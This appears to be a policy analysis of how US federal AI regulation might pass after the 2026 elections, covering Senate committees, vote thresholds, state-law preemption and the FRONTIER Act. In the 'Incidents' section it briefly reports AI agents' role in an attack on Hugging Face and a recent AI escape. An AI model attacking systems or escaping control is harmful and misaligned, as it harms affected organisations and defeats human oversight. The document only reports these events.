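On November 19 John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader to consider a select committee on AI with the "power and resources" to keep up with the technology (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. He also promised to pursue basic safety legislation in his first 100 days, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. He lost the leadership vote, so that promise matters much less.

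The incoming chairs have reasons to resist a new committee. Ron Wyden, who will lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel, but some incoming chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Schumer hasn't taken a public position on a joint committee.

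A new committee would speed up legislation only if it could write bills. Van Hollen's proposed committee could have held hearings and investigated incidents, but existing committees would still have written the bills. His committee might have helped senators learn the subject, but setting it up and staffing it would have taken time.

The change of chairs matters more to preemption. Cantwell, who co-wrote the amendment that killed the moratorium, is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, one of the main routes for a Senate AI bill. A federal ceiling on state AI rules would probably have trouble getting out of her committee.

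Van Hollen also supported a rules change proposed by Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican. It would give qualifying bipartisan bills approved by a committee a faster floor vote, but they would need a two-thirds majority to pass. That would be 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, the same as for overriding a veto. The change would save time for bills with overwhelming support but wouldn't help a bill with only 60 votes.

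### The remaining routes to enactment

The present Congress could still pass a bill before it ends on January 3. A ceiling has better odds now than it will have next year, because Republicans control the schedule and, with 53 senators, need only seven Democratic votes rather than the 16 they will need next year. But Democrats have little reason to give up state authority in December when they will control the committees in January. The AI provisions that leaders of both parties have supported for this year's defense bill concern chip exports, not duties on frontier developers.

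If H.R. 9925 expires, a reintroduced version will have to collect co-sponsors and go through committee from the start. Trahan could introduce her revision instead. The House could then pass a bill setting minimum federal standards without any Republican votes, and Democrats could campaign on that bill even if it died in the Senate.

A stand-alone law would need 60 votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature. A negotiated version might replace state rules on a few subjects, as the July bill tried to do, and leave most state laws in place. In return, it might include stronger federal duties and clearer wording. Republicans could then present the law as a national standard and Democrats as one that preserved some state powers.

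Congress could also attach frontier duties to a bill that it has to pass, such as a spending bill or next year's defense bill. Vetoing a defense bill over AI would be politically harder for Trump than vetoing a separate AI bill. But this route failed for preemption in 2025, and opponents of a floor could use the same tactic, blocking the larger bill until negotiators remove the disputed part.

An override is the least likely route. It would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to vote against their own president on a subject he connects with beating China. A severe incident might produce that many votes, but no AI bill has come close so far.

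Opponents have an easier task. They need 41 votes to block a bill, and there are 44 Republican senators, so they can lose three and still succeed. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". He presented this as advice to build a broad coalition, but the 60-vote requirement also explains why his group can still expect to influence the result after losing many of its most visible races.

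### Incidents, elections or company support?

There are three common explanations for why federal regulation has advanced at all, and the order of events shows that each explains a different part of that progress.

| Explanation | What fits | What doesn't fit | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A rush of bills after July 2026 | The June draft came first | Some law after a worse incident; no clear preference on state laws |
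| Elections | Trahan's move to a floor on November 19 | The July bill had already narrowed preemption | A floor in the House; possibly no law |
| Company support | Trade groups backed the June draft | Company-backed preemption failed twice in 2025 | A ceiling, or no law |

#### Incidents

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI admitted its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, and Erin Houchin cited a recent escape in arguing for it. But most of the bill's main ideas were already in the June draft, so the attack can't explain the original bargain. It may have affected the timing or some details.

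The attack also didn't lead to a vote. Two months later, Liccardo said he hadn't seen a serious AI bill reach the floor. Incidents seem more likely to get members to write bills than to get leaders to schedule them.

A worse incident could change that, and the version that passed might then depend on which text was ready. In early December that would probably be the July bill, which limits state law, but by spring it might be Trahan's floor. Having a finished bill could therefore help either side more than winning the argument over preemption in advance.

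#### Elections

Trahan published her floor 16 days after Democrats won Congress. The main incidents were already months old, and there is no sign that the companies changed their position on preemption in those two weeks. The election is therefore the best explanation for her change. She no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill in the House, and she had to satisfy new colleagues who had campaigned for stricter rules.

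It can't explain everything, since she and Obernolte had already cut back the preemption clause in July. The June complaints from unions, safety groups and state legislators better explain that change. Much the same groups had helped defeat preemption in 2025.

If elections decide which version passes, the House should pass a federal floor early in 2027. The Senate would be harder, because the same election left Democrats four votes short there. On this explanation, a floor would pass only if Republicans also concluded that opposing regulation is dangerous for them. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt frontier AI development, expects that position to "break dramatically", the Associated Press reported. Trump's position hasn't yet shown signs of changing.

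#### Company support

Preemption failed in 2025 even though Microsoft, Meta and the White House supported it, so company support isn't enough to pass a bill. Companies may still be able to stop a measure, especially at the White House, where Trump called off his own voluntary order in May 2026 after conversations with Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks.

The companies could use that influence to insist on a ceiling in return for accepting federal duties. If Democrats offered only a floor, companies that dislike new duties could prefer the current system of three similar state laws and a voluntary accord. That would change if more states passed stricter laws with conflicting definitions. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, so the companies may soon have more reason to want a federal law, even one that protects them less from state laws than they asked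 for in 2025.
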